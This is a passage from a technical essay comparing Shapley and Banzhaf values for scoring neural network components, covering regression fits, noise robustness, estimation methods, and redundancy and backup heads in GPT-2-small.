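A supporter of Shapley values can reply that they give every coalition size the same total weight, which the 126 coalitions of four others must share. The Banzhaf value gives coalitions of four others about 25% of the total weight and the empty coalition 0.2%. Coleman's objection is most convincing where the order of joining has no meaning. Voters may join a cause in order of enthusiasm, but a transformer's heads have no joining order, because researchers choose which heads are switched on before they run the network.

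Coleman also objected to treating a decision as a prize. In a voting game, V(S) = 1 just means that coalition S wins, but the Shapley–Shubik index divides that 1 among the voters as if it were money. It also assumes that every vote has the same amount at stake. Coleman argued that a bill has its own consequences, which "cannot be split up among those who constitute the winning coalition".

Felsenthal and Machover build on this point by distinguishing power as influence from power as a share of a prize. Leech explains that they associate the prize with office-seeking politicians, who bargain over the spoils after they win, and influence with policy-seeking voters, for whom the result is a public good that everyone receives in full and no bargain can redistribute. In their 1998 book, they doubted whether power as a prize was a coherent idea. Leech also favours the Banzhaf index, because it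 agreed better with evidence about which shareholders control British companies.

Credit for a network's output mostly resembles influence. When an image classifier recognises a zebra, no filter receives part of the answer, and the filters have nothing to bargain over. Researchers usually score filters to decide which ones to remove, repair or study, so they need to know what changes when a filter is on or off. However, one part of Coleman's complaint is weaker here. Accuracy is a real quantity, unlike the 1 that stands for a passed bill, so a researcher who reports each layer's percentage of it is dividing something like a prize.

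### The best linear prediction

The Banzhaf value has another interpretation that does not depend on voting. Suppose a researcher wants to predict V(S) for any coalition by giving each component a fixed score and adding up the scores of the components that are on. Write xᵢ = 1 if component i is on and xᵢ = 0 if it is off. The prediction is

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ.

Suppose we choose the constant a₀ and the slopes a₁ to aₙ to minimize the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ coalitions. Hammer and Holzman proved in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992) that the best slopes are the Banzhaf values.

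To prove this, suppose the errors over all coalitions containing i had a nonzero average. Changing aᵢ by that average would reduce the squared error for those coalitions and affect no others, because xᵢ = 0 everywhere else. The best fit's errors over these coalitions must therefore average zero. The same argument for a₀ shows that the errors average zero over all coalitions, and so also over those without i. The fit therefore has the same average as V within each group, the coalitions with i and those without. The difference between V's two averages is the Banzhaf value of i, and it must equal the difference between the fit's two averages, which is aᵢ because every other component is on in half of the coalitions in each group and its contribution cancels.

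Suppose a network needs two heads to both be on to answer correctly, so V is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Each head makes a difference only when the other is on, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. Hammer and Holzman's formula gives the best fit as −1/4 + (x₁ + x₂)/2.

| Heads on | V | Best linear fit | Fit forced to match V(∅) and V(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
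| Second only | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The best fit is wrong by 1/4 in every row, so its total squared error is 1/4. No straight-line rule can do better, because the heads matter only in combination. The last column is right for the empty and the intact network, but its total squared error is 1/2.

With two components, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are always equal. With three heads that must all be on, the Banzhaf values are 1/4 and the Shapley values are 1/3. The best linear fit, whose slopes are the Banzhaf values, has a total squared error of 0.5. Adding up the Shapley values, starting from zero, gives an error of about 1.67. Most of that difference comes from starting at zero, since the Shapley slopes with a freely chosen constant have an error of only 0.54. In larger groups, the two sets of slopes can differ much more.

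The Shapley value also solves a fitting problem. Hammer and Holzman cite a 1985 result by Charnes and colleagues, who required the fit to match V(N) and gave more weight to errors on very small and very large coalitions. Choosing between the indices can therefore mean choosing which ablated networks the scores should predict well.

### Scores that do not add up

The standard objection to Banzhaf values is that they do not add up to the performance they are meant to explain. In the game with three heads, they add up to 3/4, although switching on all three heads raises the network's performance from 0 to 1.

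If the aim is prediction, the slopes need not add up to V(N) − V(∅). The quarter is missing because no set of fixed scores can reproduce an all-or-nothing effect. A researcher can test how serious this is by ablating new sets of components and comparing the predictions with the results. Scores that do add up give the right total for the intact network but may still predict badly when components are ablated.

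Hammer and Holzman also considered the best equally weighted fit that matches V at both the empty and the intact network. This fit shifts every Banzhaf value by the same amount so that they add up to the rise in V between the two. In their example, the Banzhaf values add up to 3.5 but V rises by only 3. If the game includes a sixth player who never affects the outcome, the correction subtracts 1/12 from each player's value, which leaves the idle player with −1/12. Dividing all the Banzhaf values by their sum keeps the idle player at zero, but the rescaled values are no longer the best slopes.

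For many uses, the total doesn't matter. Pruning needs only a ranking, and multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. But the best fit can be inaccurate for the intact network. In the game with three heads, it predicts 1/2 for that network, where the true value is 1. The fit is accurate on average over all eight coalitions, but a researcher who cares mainly about the intact network may reasonably prefer a fit that gives it more weight.

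### Noise in the value function

Wang and Jia's argument for equal weights, in *Data Banzhaf* (2022), concerns measurement error. They scored training examples, treating each example as a player and defining V(S) as the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. Training involves random choices, so the same S gives a different accuracy each time.

This can make a ranking unreliable. Wang and Jia scored 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.86 for Banzhaf values, about 0.04 for Shapley values, and about 0.001 for leaving out one example at a time, which is the equivalent of single ablation. Unrelated rankings would have an average correlation of about zero.

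They also proved that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores always add up to the total, though all semivalues share its other properties. A semivalue averages a player's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. The Banzhaf value and single ablation are also semivalues.

Wang and Jia proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. The safety margin is the size of the smallest disturbance to V that could make the semivalue rank two players wrongly or equally when they are distinguishable by a margin τ. Players i and j are distinguishable by τ if, at every coalition size, adding i raises V by at least τ more than adding j does, on average over the coalitions of that size that lack both. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to V over all 2ⁿ coalitions.

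Noise does the most damage when it falls on the coalitions with the most weight. Single ablation depends on very few measurements, so an error in one of them can change the ranking. Banzhaf values give all coalitions equal weight, so no measurement counts more than the others. By Wang and Jia's formulas, the Banzhaf margin for ten players is 2.7 times the Shapley margin and 16 times the margin for single ablation. The gap widens quickly because the Banzhaf margin doubles with every two players added.

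The theorem is narrower than these ratios suggest. It concerns the worst possible noise, which Wang and Jia acknowledge may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known. It also concerns exact scores, so it does not cover the error from sampling only some of the coalitions.

The requirement that a pair be distinguishable at every size excludes many cases that matter in networks. In the earlier voting game with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 4, the strong voter and a weak voter do not qualify. Neither can win alone, so the difference between them is zero when nobody else votes yes. Similarly, if a heavily ablated network performs at chance whichever component is added, no pair of components is distinguishable at that size, and the theorem does not guarantee how any pair will be ranked.

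A stable ranking may also be less useful than an unstable one. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, Banzhaf values did better than Shapley values on eight, equally well on one and worse on four, sometimes by a wide margin. When they used the scores to decide how often each example should appear in training, Banzhaf values gave higher accuracy than Shapley values on 12 datasets and the same on the other, though most of the gains were below one percentage point.

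The theorem doesn't require the players to be training examples, so it also holds for network components. Whether it matters for them depends on how noisy V is. A trained network with a fixed set of filters ablated always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Noise enters when researchers measure V on a random batch, as Ghorbani and Zou did, or replace a component's output with one from a random input. With a batch of 128 images, accuracy has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points, far more than most filters contribute. Researchers who score components can reduce the noise by testing the ablated network on more images, which is simpler than changing the index and takes much less computation than retraining a model many times.

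### Estimating Banzhaf values

Equal weights also make sampling simpler. A researcher can draw each coalition by flipping a coin for every component, then measure V once for that coalition. The estimate for component i is the average V of the sampled coalitions that contain i minus the average V of those that do not. Every measurement contributes to every component's score. Wang and Jia call this maximum sample reuse, and they proved that no other semivalue is a difference between two averages of this kind. The number of measurements needed to estimate every score to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of components.

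That guarantee can still leave a large error at realistic sample sizes. The two averages compare coalitions that differ in many components besides i, and the effects of those other components add noise. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by using the regression result directly. It draws a random sample of coalitions, measures V for each, and finds the best linear fit to the sample. The fit estimates all the scores at once, so it accounts for which other components were on. For every coalition drawn, the method also measures the complement, in which every switch is reversed, so each component is on in exactly half of the sample.

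Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with between 8 and 241 input features, using 20 measurements of V per feature. Their models were built from decision trees, so they could calculate the exact Banzhaf values for comparison. The median squared error, relative to the size of the true scores, was at most 0.12% for Kernel Banzhaf. It was between 0.2% and 1.7% when they estimated each feature's score separately, and between 3.7% and 5.5% for maximum sample reuse. Maximum sample reuse was therefore less accurate than estimating each score separately, although Wang and Jia had found the opposite on a small artificial dataset.

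The error of Kernel Banzhaf depends on how nearly V is a sum of separate contributions. If V is exactly such a sum, the method can recover every score exactly from as few as two measurements per component. It needs two because a coalition and its complement together supply only one independent equation for the scores. If components interact strongly, it needs more measurements. Hammer and Holzman's 1992 regression theorem covers any real-valued V, including one that falls when a component joins, although Liu and colleagues describe it as limited to yes-or-no games in which adding a player never hurts.

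At the same rate of 20 measurements per component, scoring BERT's 144 attention heads would take a modest 2,880 ablated networks. That rate may be too low for heads, however, because Liu and colleagues scored input features, and heads may interact more strongly.

### Linear fits to ablated networks

The component method closest to this approach is COAR (component attribution via regression), which Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For each image, they set random groups of components to zero and record the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. They then fit a linear function that predicts the margin from which components are on. Each component's slope is its attribution score for that image.

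They tested COAR on three image classifiers. Two were convolutional networks, with 2,306 and 22,720 filters. The third was a transformer, in which they treated each of 82,944 rows of parameters as a component. In each trial, they ablated 10% of the components in the smallest network and 5% in the other two. The number of trials ranged from 50,000 to 200,000.

Shah and colleagues then ablated new random groups and checked how well the predicted margins correlated with the real ones. COAR did better than neuron conductance, single ablation and two other methods in all three networks, at every fraction of ablated components they tried. This is good evidence that researchers can learn more by averaging over many partly ablated networks than by removing one component at a time, even when most of the network stays on. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose which components to ablate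 to edit a network without retraining it, for example to correct a mistake or make it forget a class of images.

COAR's slopes should be close to bᵢ(t), the average marginal contribution at keep probability t, with t at 0.90 or 0.95. This is an inference from a theorem in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010), which generalises Hammer and Holzman's result to coalitions in which each player takes part independently with a chosen probability. If that probability is t for every player, the best-fitting slopes are exactly bᵢ(t). COAR's slopes are not plain Banzhaf values, which would require ablating about half of the components in each trial.

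The keep probability t can change the scores considerably. In a network that works as long as any two of three components are on, a component is decisive when exactly one of the others is on, so bᵢ(t) is 2t(1 − t). This is 0.5 at t = 1/2, which is the Banzhaf value, but 0.18 at t = 0.9 and about 0.1 at t = 0.95. The right score depends on how much damage a researcher wants to predict.

COAR also departs from the theorem by ablating the same number of components every time. In the smallest network it always removes about 231 filters, while independent draws would usually remove between 202 and 260. That difference is small, but when the number is fixed, every slope can rise by the same amount and the constant can fall to compensate, without changing any prediction. The data therefore determine the differences between components' scores, but not the overall level of the scores.

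### Banzhaf values and interactions between heads

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures effects that depend on combinations of components, as well as the separate effect of each one. It builds on SPEX, an earlier method for language models that searches for the few combinations with large effects. SPEX can handle about 1,000 input features, but with 100 features it needs about 20,000 runs of the model. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. ProxySPEX uses this pattern to produce equally accurate explanations with about a tenth as many runs.

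It draws coalitions uniformly at random, measures V for each, and trains a set of small decision trees to predict the results. It then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, one number for each combination T of components:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × V(S).

The sum runs over all coalitions S. For a single component i, the sign is negative when i is on and positive when it is off. F({i}) is therefore half the average of V with i off minus half the average with i on. The Banzhaf value is −2F({i}).

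The Shapley value of i also uses the coefficients of larger combinations that contain i and have an odd number of members. It divides each coefficient by the size of its combination, adds the results and multiplies by −2. In the game with three heads that must all be on, F({i}) and the coefficient for all three heads are both −1/8. The Banzhaf value is −2 times F({i}), or 1/4. The Shapley value adds a third of 1/4 for the combination of all three heads, which makes 1/3. Each component's Shapley value therefore includes a share of the effects of some combinations, while Banzhaf values leave all such effects to be reported separately.

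Butler and colleagues tried the method on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. V was accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history, with the heads outside S set to zero. They pruned heads from three groups of layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, and tested accuracy on new questions. They compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, a linear regression that shrinks its slopes and sets the smallest ones to zero, and with the best of 5,000 random choices of heads. ProxySPEX kept accuracy higher than both in all three groups, however many heads they removed. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

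The LASSO was probably fitted to the same uniformly drawn coalitions. If so, its slopes should approximate Banzhaf values, apart from the shrinkage, and the experiment is close to a test of Banzhaf values for attention heads. A method that also used interactions did better than the LASSO. The experiment did not include Shapley values. For input features, Butler and colleagues cite earlier results in which Shapley-based scores predicted a model's output worse than guessing its average, while the LASSO did much better. However, their measure of accuracy counts all coalitions equally, which favours Banzhaf values by design.

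Examples of neurons or attention heads scored with the plain Banzhaf value are hard to find. The earlier machine-learning uses that Wang and Jia list are all for input features, and Liu and colleagues add only the valuation of training data. Work on components has mostly used Shapley values instead. For instance, *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) treats removing one channel of a convolutional network at a time as a special case of a Shapley framework, and Bouchaffra scored attention heads with an approximate Shapley value. The case for Banzhaf values therefore has much more support from theory than from experiments on networks, and comparing the two indices directly on the same heads would do more to settle the question than further theoretical work.

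## The case against one score per component

Supporters of Shapley and Banzhaf values disagree about how to average a component's marginal contributions, while other researchers object to averaging them at all. These critics argue that when components can replace one another, importance belongs to sets of components, and one number per component cannot identify those sets.

### Cooperation and redundancy

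The argument rests on interactions. The interaction between two components is the damage from ablating both, minus the damage from ablating each one separately. If D(A) is the drop in V when the components in A are removed from the intact network, then

I(i, j) = D({i, j}) − D({i}) − D({j}).

A positive interaction indicates redundancy, because each component can compensate for the loss of the other. A negative interaction indicates cooperation, because each component depends on the other, so once one is removed, removing the second does little further harm. Some papers measure the interaction by switching components on instead of removing them, which reverses the sign.

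Three games with two components each show what the indices miss.

| The network works if | Shapley and Banzhaf value of each | Single ablation of each | Joint ablation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either is on | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (Each adds half the performance) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two components, both indices average a component's contribution when the other is on and its contribution when the other is off, so every component in the table gets 1/2. But ablating one component destroys performance in the first game and changes nothing in the second.

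The same thing happens in larger networks. For any value function V, the damage D from ablating a set of components is a second value function. The amount component i adds to a set A under D equals the amount it adds under V when the components in A are off and all the others are on. Both indices give A and the set of those other components the same weight, so i has the same score under V and D. But the interaction between any two components changes sign, so components that cooperate under one function are redundant under the other.

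### Self-repair in GPT-2-small

Researchers have studied redundancy most closely in GPT-2-small, a language model with 144 attention heads. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a group of heads that includes three "name movers", which help write the correct name to the output.

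Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how strongly the model prefers the correct name by the margin between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average margin was 2.57, and ablating all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. Eight backup heads, which do little in the intact network, contribute more once the name movers are ablated.

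| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate ablations added together. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is larger than the effect of removing either group alone.

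Shapley and Banzhaf values would both capture importance that single ablation misses here. If each group is one voter and every other head stays on, the name movers contribute 0.28 when the backups are on and 1.00 when they are off, so both indices give them the average, 0.64. The backups get 0.66. These scores reflect the groups' joint importance much better than the single-ablation scores of 0.28 and 0.30, but they don't show that one group replaces the other.

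The scores also hide which group normally writes the answer. In the intact network, the name movers add 2.52 directly to the margin and the backups only 0.57. But V can take the same values whether both groups always write the answer or one writes it only when the other fails. No score computed from V alone, including interaction scores, can distinguish those cases.

The eight backups account for only about half of the repair. When the name movers are removed, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39, so their net effect is no longer against the correct name.

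*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition between heads already exists in the intact network. On the same task, it identifies seven heads that follow its rule for how a head responds to ablation strength, and all seven are counterweights. If this is right, some apparent self-repair is just a counterweight's effect shrinking when there is less for it to oppose.

Other explanations of self-repair do not involve backup heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites Rushing and Nanda, who attribute some self-repair to LayerNorm and some to a small number of neurons. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a roughly constant size, so removing one head's output enlarges the share of everything that remains.

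### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the name-mover result into a method for finding backups. The researcher chooses a primary set P, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u twice, first in the intact network and then in a network that already lacks P. The score is the growth in that effect:

score(u) = E(u, with P off) − E(u, with P on).

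E measures how much the output changes across the whole vocabulary. It is the variance of the changes in the tokens' logits, weighted by the probability the intact network gives each token and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount does not change E, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method does not require the correct answer, and scoring the 141 candidate heads takes only 283 ablated versions of the network.

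The change in u's effect on the logits combines all of u's interactions with P. If P contains heads p and q, the change is the sum of u's interaction with p, its interaction with q, and a three-way interaction among u, p and q. The method measures only this sum, in which positive and negative interactions can cancel.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the conditional co-ablation score could find the eight known backup heads. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, single ablation 0.603, and the best of the standard attribution scores computed on the intact network 0.665. However, only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were known backups.

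Several controls support the result. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so the comparison between the two states matters. Gong and colleagues also checked whether any similar damage would expose the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. Using those sets as P gave an average of about 0.40, worse than guessing. Holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed raised the main result to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain it. Mean ablation gave 0.974.

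They also tested whether the top eight heads compensate when the name movers are removed. They removed the name movers and held those eight heads at their outputs from the intact network, so the heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads fixed instead.

Gong and colleagues prove a narrower theoretical result, that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an idle component in the intact network. In their example, the backup's output counts only when P is off. While P is on, the backup and an idle component have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so any score based on those measurements must be the same for both.

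The proof does not cover Shapley or Banzhaf values, because they also use networks with P off. If P is treated as one voter, the example is a game in which either P or the backup is enough, so both indices give the backup 1/2 and the idle component 0. But most sampled networks that lack the name movers also lack many unrelated heads, which conditional co-ablation leaves on.

The intact network also contains more information than a score can use under the proof's assumptions. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with the size of the name movers' output, and the ranking reached 0.93 without ablating anything. Because this ranking relates each head to other heads, it fits the critics' view that importance is a property of sets.

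The method depends on which heads the researcher puts in the primary set, P. One name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the result to 0.74. The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across twelve tests on four groups of GPT-2-small heads, the rank correlation between the score and measured repair averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads the method chose along with the primary set did more damage than removing random heads, but a gradient method that used only the intact network did slightly better on average.

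### Different circuits for the same task

Backup heads take over after damage, but a network may also contain several working routes at once. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections between components that could do the name task alone. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections (each about 4% of the total), that chose the correct name every time and shared 96 connections. In another experiment, they found a working set of three connections. Excluding any one of the three still left other sets that worked well.

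Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for one task coexist in normal operation. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because it used an optimiser to search for sets of connections that would perform the task with every other connection zeroed. Such a set may contribute little when the whole network is running.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found more shared structure. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a sequence-copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but each worked on the words used to find the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A single score may therefore describe parts of the core fairly well but mislead about the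 interchangeable parts around it.

### Replacing the average

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives each component three numbers. Uniqueness is the component's lowest marginal contribution to any coalition. Redundancy is what it contributes alone minus that lowest value, and synergy is its highest marginal contribution minus what it contributes alone. When the network needs both of two components, each has a synergy of 1 and no redundancy. When either one is enough, each has a redundancy of 1 and no synergy. The three numbers therefore distinguish these two cases, whereas a component's Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same in both.

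The theorem by Aghilar and colleagues concerns scores for pairs. Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that shows whether the sum is odd. Replacing any input with a random value makes both outputs equally likely, so the inputs are useful only as a group of three. Some interaction indices, including Faith-Shap, give every pair a score of zero and so miss the effect. Others, including the Shapley interaction index, give each pair a score of magnitude 1/4, which makes a three-way effect look like three separate pair effects. Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and it does not rule out reporting the three-way interaction.

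Aghilar and colleagues also applied their method to ten heads involved in GPT-2-small's name task, measuring all 1,024 coalitions with mean ablation. One name mover lowered the margin by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten switched on, but raised it by 0.78 in its best coalition. Another raised the margin by 0.15 alone but lowered it by 1.21 in its worst coalition. They interpret the second result as a sign of backup behaviour. However, pure redundancy would only reduce a head's contribution to zero, and this head lowered the margin. Their redundancy number therefore mixes replacement with interference.

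The results for pairs are also less clear than the paper suggests. It describes same-role pairs of heads as mainly redundant, but pairs among the three name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy. Wang and Jia's objection about noise also applies to the highest and lowest contributions, because each depends on a single coalition.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, keep one score per variable but replace the Shapley average of its contributions with the minimum. They do this mainly to choose variables for statistical models and drop those that add nothing once the others are known. In one example, the first variable influences the second, the second influences the third, and the third influences the outcome. Only the third is needed, but all three have positive Shapley values (1/3, 5/6 and 11/6). Their minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so the method correctly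 drops the first two.

This works under one condition: a variable that adds nothing to one set must also add nothing to any larger set. A component that needs a partner violates it. Each component has a minimum of 0 both in the game where both are needed, because it adds nothing alone, and in the game where either is enough, because it adds nothing when the other is on. Dropping every component with a minimum of 0 would make the network fail in both games. Zheng and Raskutti suggest attention heads as a possible application, but acknowledge that strong redundancy or reorganisation after ablation may violate their condition.

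### Responsibility for one outcome

Power indices average over possible votes. Another tradition measures how close each voter came to being decisive in the actual vote. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern 2018, first published in 2004) calls this the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make the voter decisive.

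In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch to make the result 6–5, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. With eleven voters and a simple majority, each voter has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/11 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.25 in both cases, because these indices don't depend on how anyone voted.

When both components are on, each has a responsibility of 1 if the network needs both, and 1/2 if either one is enough. One number per component can therefore distinguish cooperation from redundancy if it describes a particular state of the network. But it doesn't identify a component's partners, and it can take a long search to find k, the smallest number of other components that must be changed to make this one critical. GPT-2-small still preferred the correct name on about 71% of prompts without the name movers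 and backups, so making one name mover critical would often require changing heads outside those two groups as well.

The result also depends on which changes count as possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters, with 8 and 3 votes, who both support the winner. If the larger block can split 4–4, the smaller block could become decisive, so its responsibility is 1/2, but if blocks cannot split, it can never be decisive. Similarly, a researcher can turn a head down gradually as well as switch it off. When Gong and colleagues gradually turned down the name movers, the backups' output grew with each step.

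Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, defines blame as expected responsibility over the situations a person considers possible. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. One could similarly average a component's responsibility over prompts, starting from the intact network each time, whereas Shapley and Banzhaf values also average over damaged networks.

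### The defenders' reply

Supporters of an index can accept most of these points. Pruning a network or deciding which heads to inspect first requires a ranking, and one number per component provides it. Gong and colleagues also rank heads by a single number, but that number depends on the chosen primary set. Shapley and Banzhaf values require no such choice, so researchers can use them to find that both the name movers and the backups matter before knowing which heads belong to which group.

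Researchers can also supplement either index with an interaction score for each pair of components. This score averages the pair's interaction over coalitions of the other components, with equal weights in the Banzhaf version and weights that depend on coalition size in the Shapley version. A network with only two components has no others to average over, so both versions give the interactions in the first table and distinguish its three games.

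The difficulty is the number of interactions. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. ProxySPEX deals with this by searching for the few combinations that have large effects.

Pairwise interactions are nearly enough to identify the name movers' backup heads. When Gong and colleagues added up each head's separate interactions with the three name movers and ignored the higher-order terms, they recovered the backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.927, close to the full method's 0.941. They measured those interactions in an otherwise intact network, and interactions averaged over heavily ablated networks might not work as well.

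## How each index credits many interchangeable weak components

The two indices can score a component very differently when it belongs to a group of interchangeable components. In a group of nine, a component's Shapley value can be 28 times its Banzhaf value or less than half of it, depending on how many of the nine the network needs.

### Nine identical components

Suppose n components are identical, and V is 1 when at least k of them are on and 0 otherwise. This is a voting game in which every voter has one vote and the quota is k. A component is decisive when exactly k − 1 of the others are on.

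A component's Shapley value is its chance of being decisive when the components join in random order. The kth component to join is the decisive one, and each component has a 1/n chance of being kth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/n, whatever k is.

For the Banzhaf value, write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other components, C(n − 1, k − 1) have exactly k − 1 members, so

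βᵢ = C(n − 1, k − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

With nine components, the scores are as follows.

| Number that must be on (k) | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Banzhaf total for all nine | Single ablation of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.004 (1/256) | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.219 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.273 | 2.46 | 0 |
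| 6 | 0.111 | 0.219 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.004 (1/256) | 0.04 | 1 |

If a coin flip decides whether each of the other eight components is on, three to five of them are on about 71% of the time. A component is therefore decisive fairly often when the network needs about half the group. It is almost never decisive when one component is enough or when all nine are necessary, because the other eight are rarely all off or all on. Single ablation gives zero in every row except the last.

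Few networks jump from failure to success at a single value of k. If V depends only on how many of the nine components are on, it is a sum of these threshold games, each weighted by how much V rises at that k. If accuracy rises by 90 points in total, each component's Shapley value is 10 points, whatever the shape of the curve. The Banzhaf value is also 10 points if accuracy rises in nine equal steps, but it is 24.6 points if the whole rise comes with the fifth component and 0.35 points if it comes with the first. This is because the Banzhaf value depends mostly on the curve's slope near the middle, while the Shapley value is the average slope over the whole curve.

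### Large groups and the square-root rule

When a simple majority of a large group is enough, the Banzhaf value of each component is close to

√(2 / (πn)).

This approximation gives 0.266 for n = 9, where the exact value is 0.273. The square root appears because the number of components left on by coin flips varies over a range that grows in proportion to √n, so the chance of landing exactly in the middle shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The Shapley value, 1/n, shrinks faster.

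The group's total Banzhaf value therefore grows with its size, from about 8 for 101 components to about 80 for 10,001, although V still rises only from 0 to 1. If a network contains two separate groups of equal worth, one with 9 components and one with 101, and each needs a majority of its members, the larger group gets 77% of the normalised Banzhaf credit. The Shapley value divides the credit equally between the two groups.

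In 1946, Penrose applied the square-root rule to the United Nations, suggesting that countries should have seats in proportion to the square root of their populations (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021, *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*). If one country has 100 times as many voters as another, each of its citizens is only a tenth as likely to decide a national vote, so the country needs ten times the power in the assembly to give its citizens the same influence over the assembly's decisions.

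The rule fails when the quota is far from half. If a network needs 75 of 99 identical components, each has a Banzhaf value of about one in seven million, because turning each component on or off by coin flip almost never leaves that many on. Each component's Shapley value is still 1/99.

### Comparing the group with another component

Normalising the Banzhaf values hides how they differ from the Shapley values within the group, because every component then gets 1/9 under both indices in every row of the table. The difference reappears when the network also contains components outside the group.

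Suppose a tenth component adds 1 to V whenever it is on, regardless of the other nine. Ablating either this component or the whole group of nine lowers V by 1. The tenth component's Shapley value is 1 and the nine values add up to 1, so it gets half the Shapley credit for every k. Its Banzhaf value is also 1, but the group's total varies with k. The tenth component gets about 97% of the normalised Banzhaf credit if any one of the nine is enough, about 50% if three are needed, and about 29% if five are needed.

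The two indices can also rank the components differently. If the lone component adds only 0.2, its Shapley value is still higher than that of any of the nine components in the group, but its Banzhaf value is lower than all of theirs when k is 4, 5 or 6.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar effect on a map with 50 customers and 20 possible sites for a facility such as a hospital. V is the total benefit customers get, each from the nearest open site. One site far from the others ranks higher by Banzhaf value than by Shapley value, while a site with several close neighbours ranks lower. When components can replace one another, the Banzhaf value favours those with few substitutes more than the Shapley value does.

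### Merging two components

These comparisons depend on what counts as one component. A researcher can score a whole attention head or each dimension of its output, and can treat two heads with the same function as two components or as one. Two heads treated as one are always switched on or off together.

The Banzhaf value has a useful property here, which Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used to characterise it. When two components merge, the new component's score is exactly the sum of the old scores. To see why, fix the state of all the other components. Write V₀ for performance with both i and j off, Vᵢ and Vⱼ for performance with only one of them on, and Vᵢⱼ for performance with both on. Since the other member of the pair is on half the time, the average contributions are

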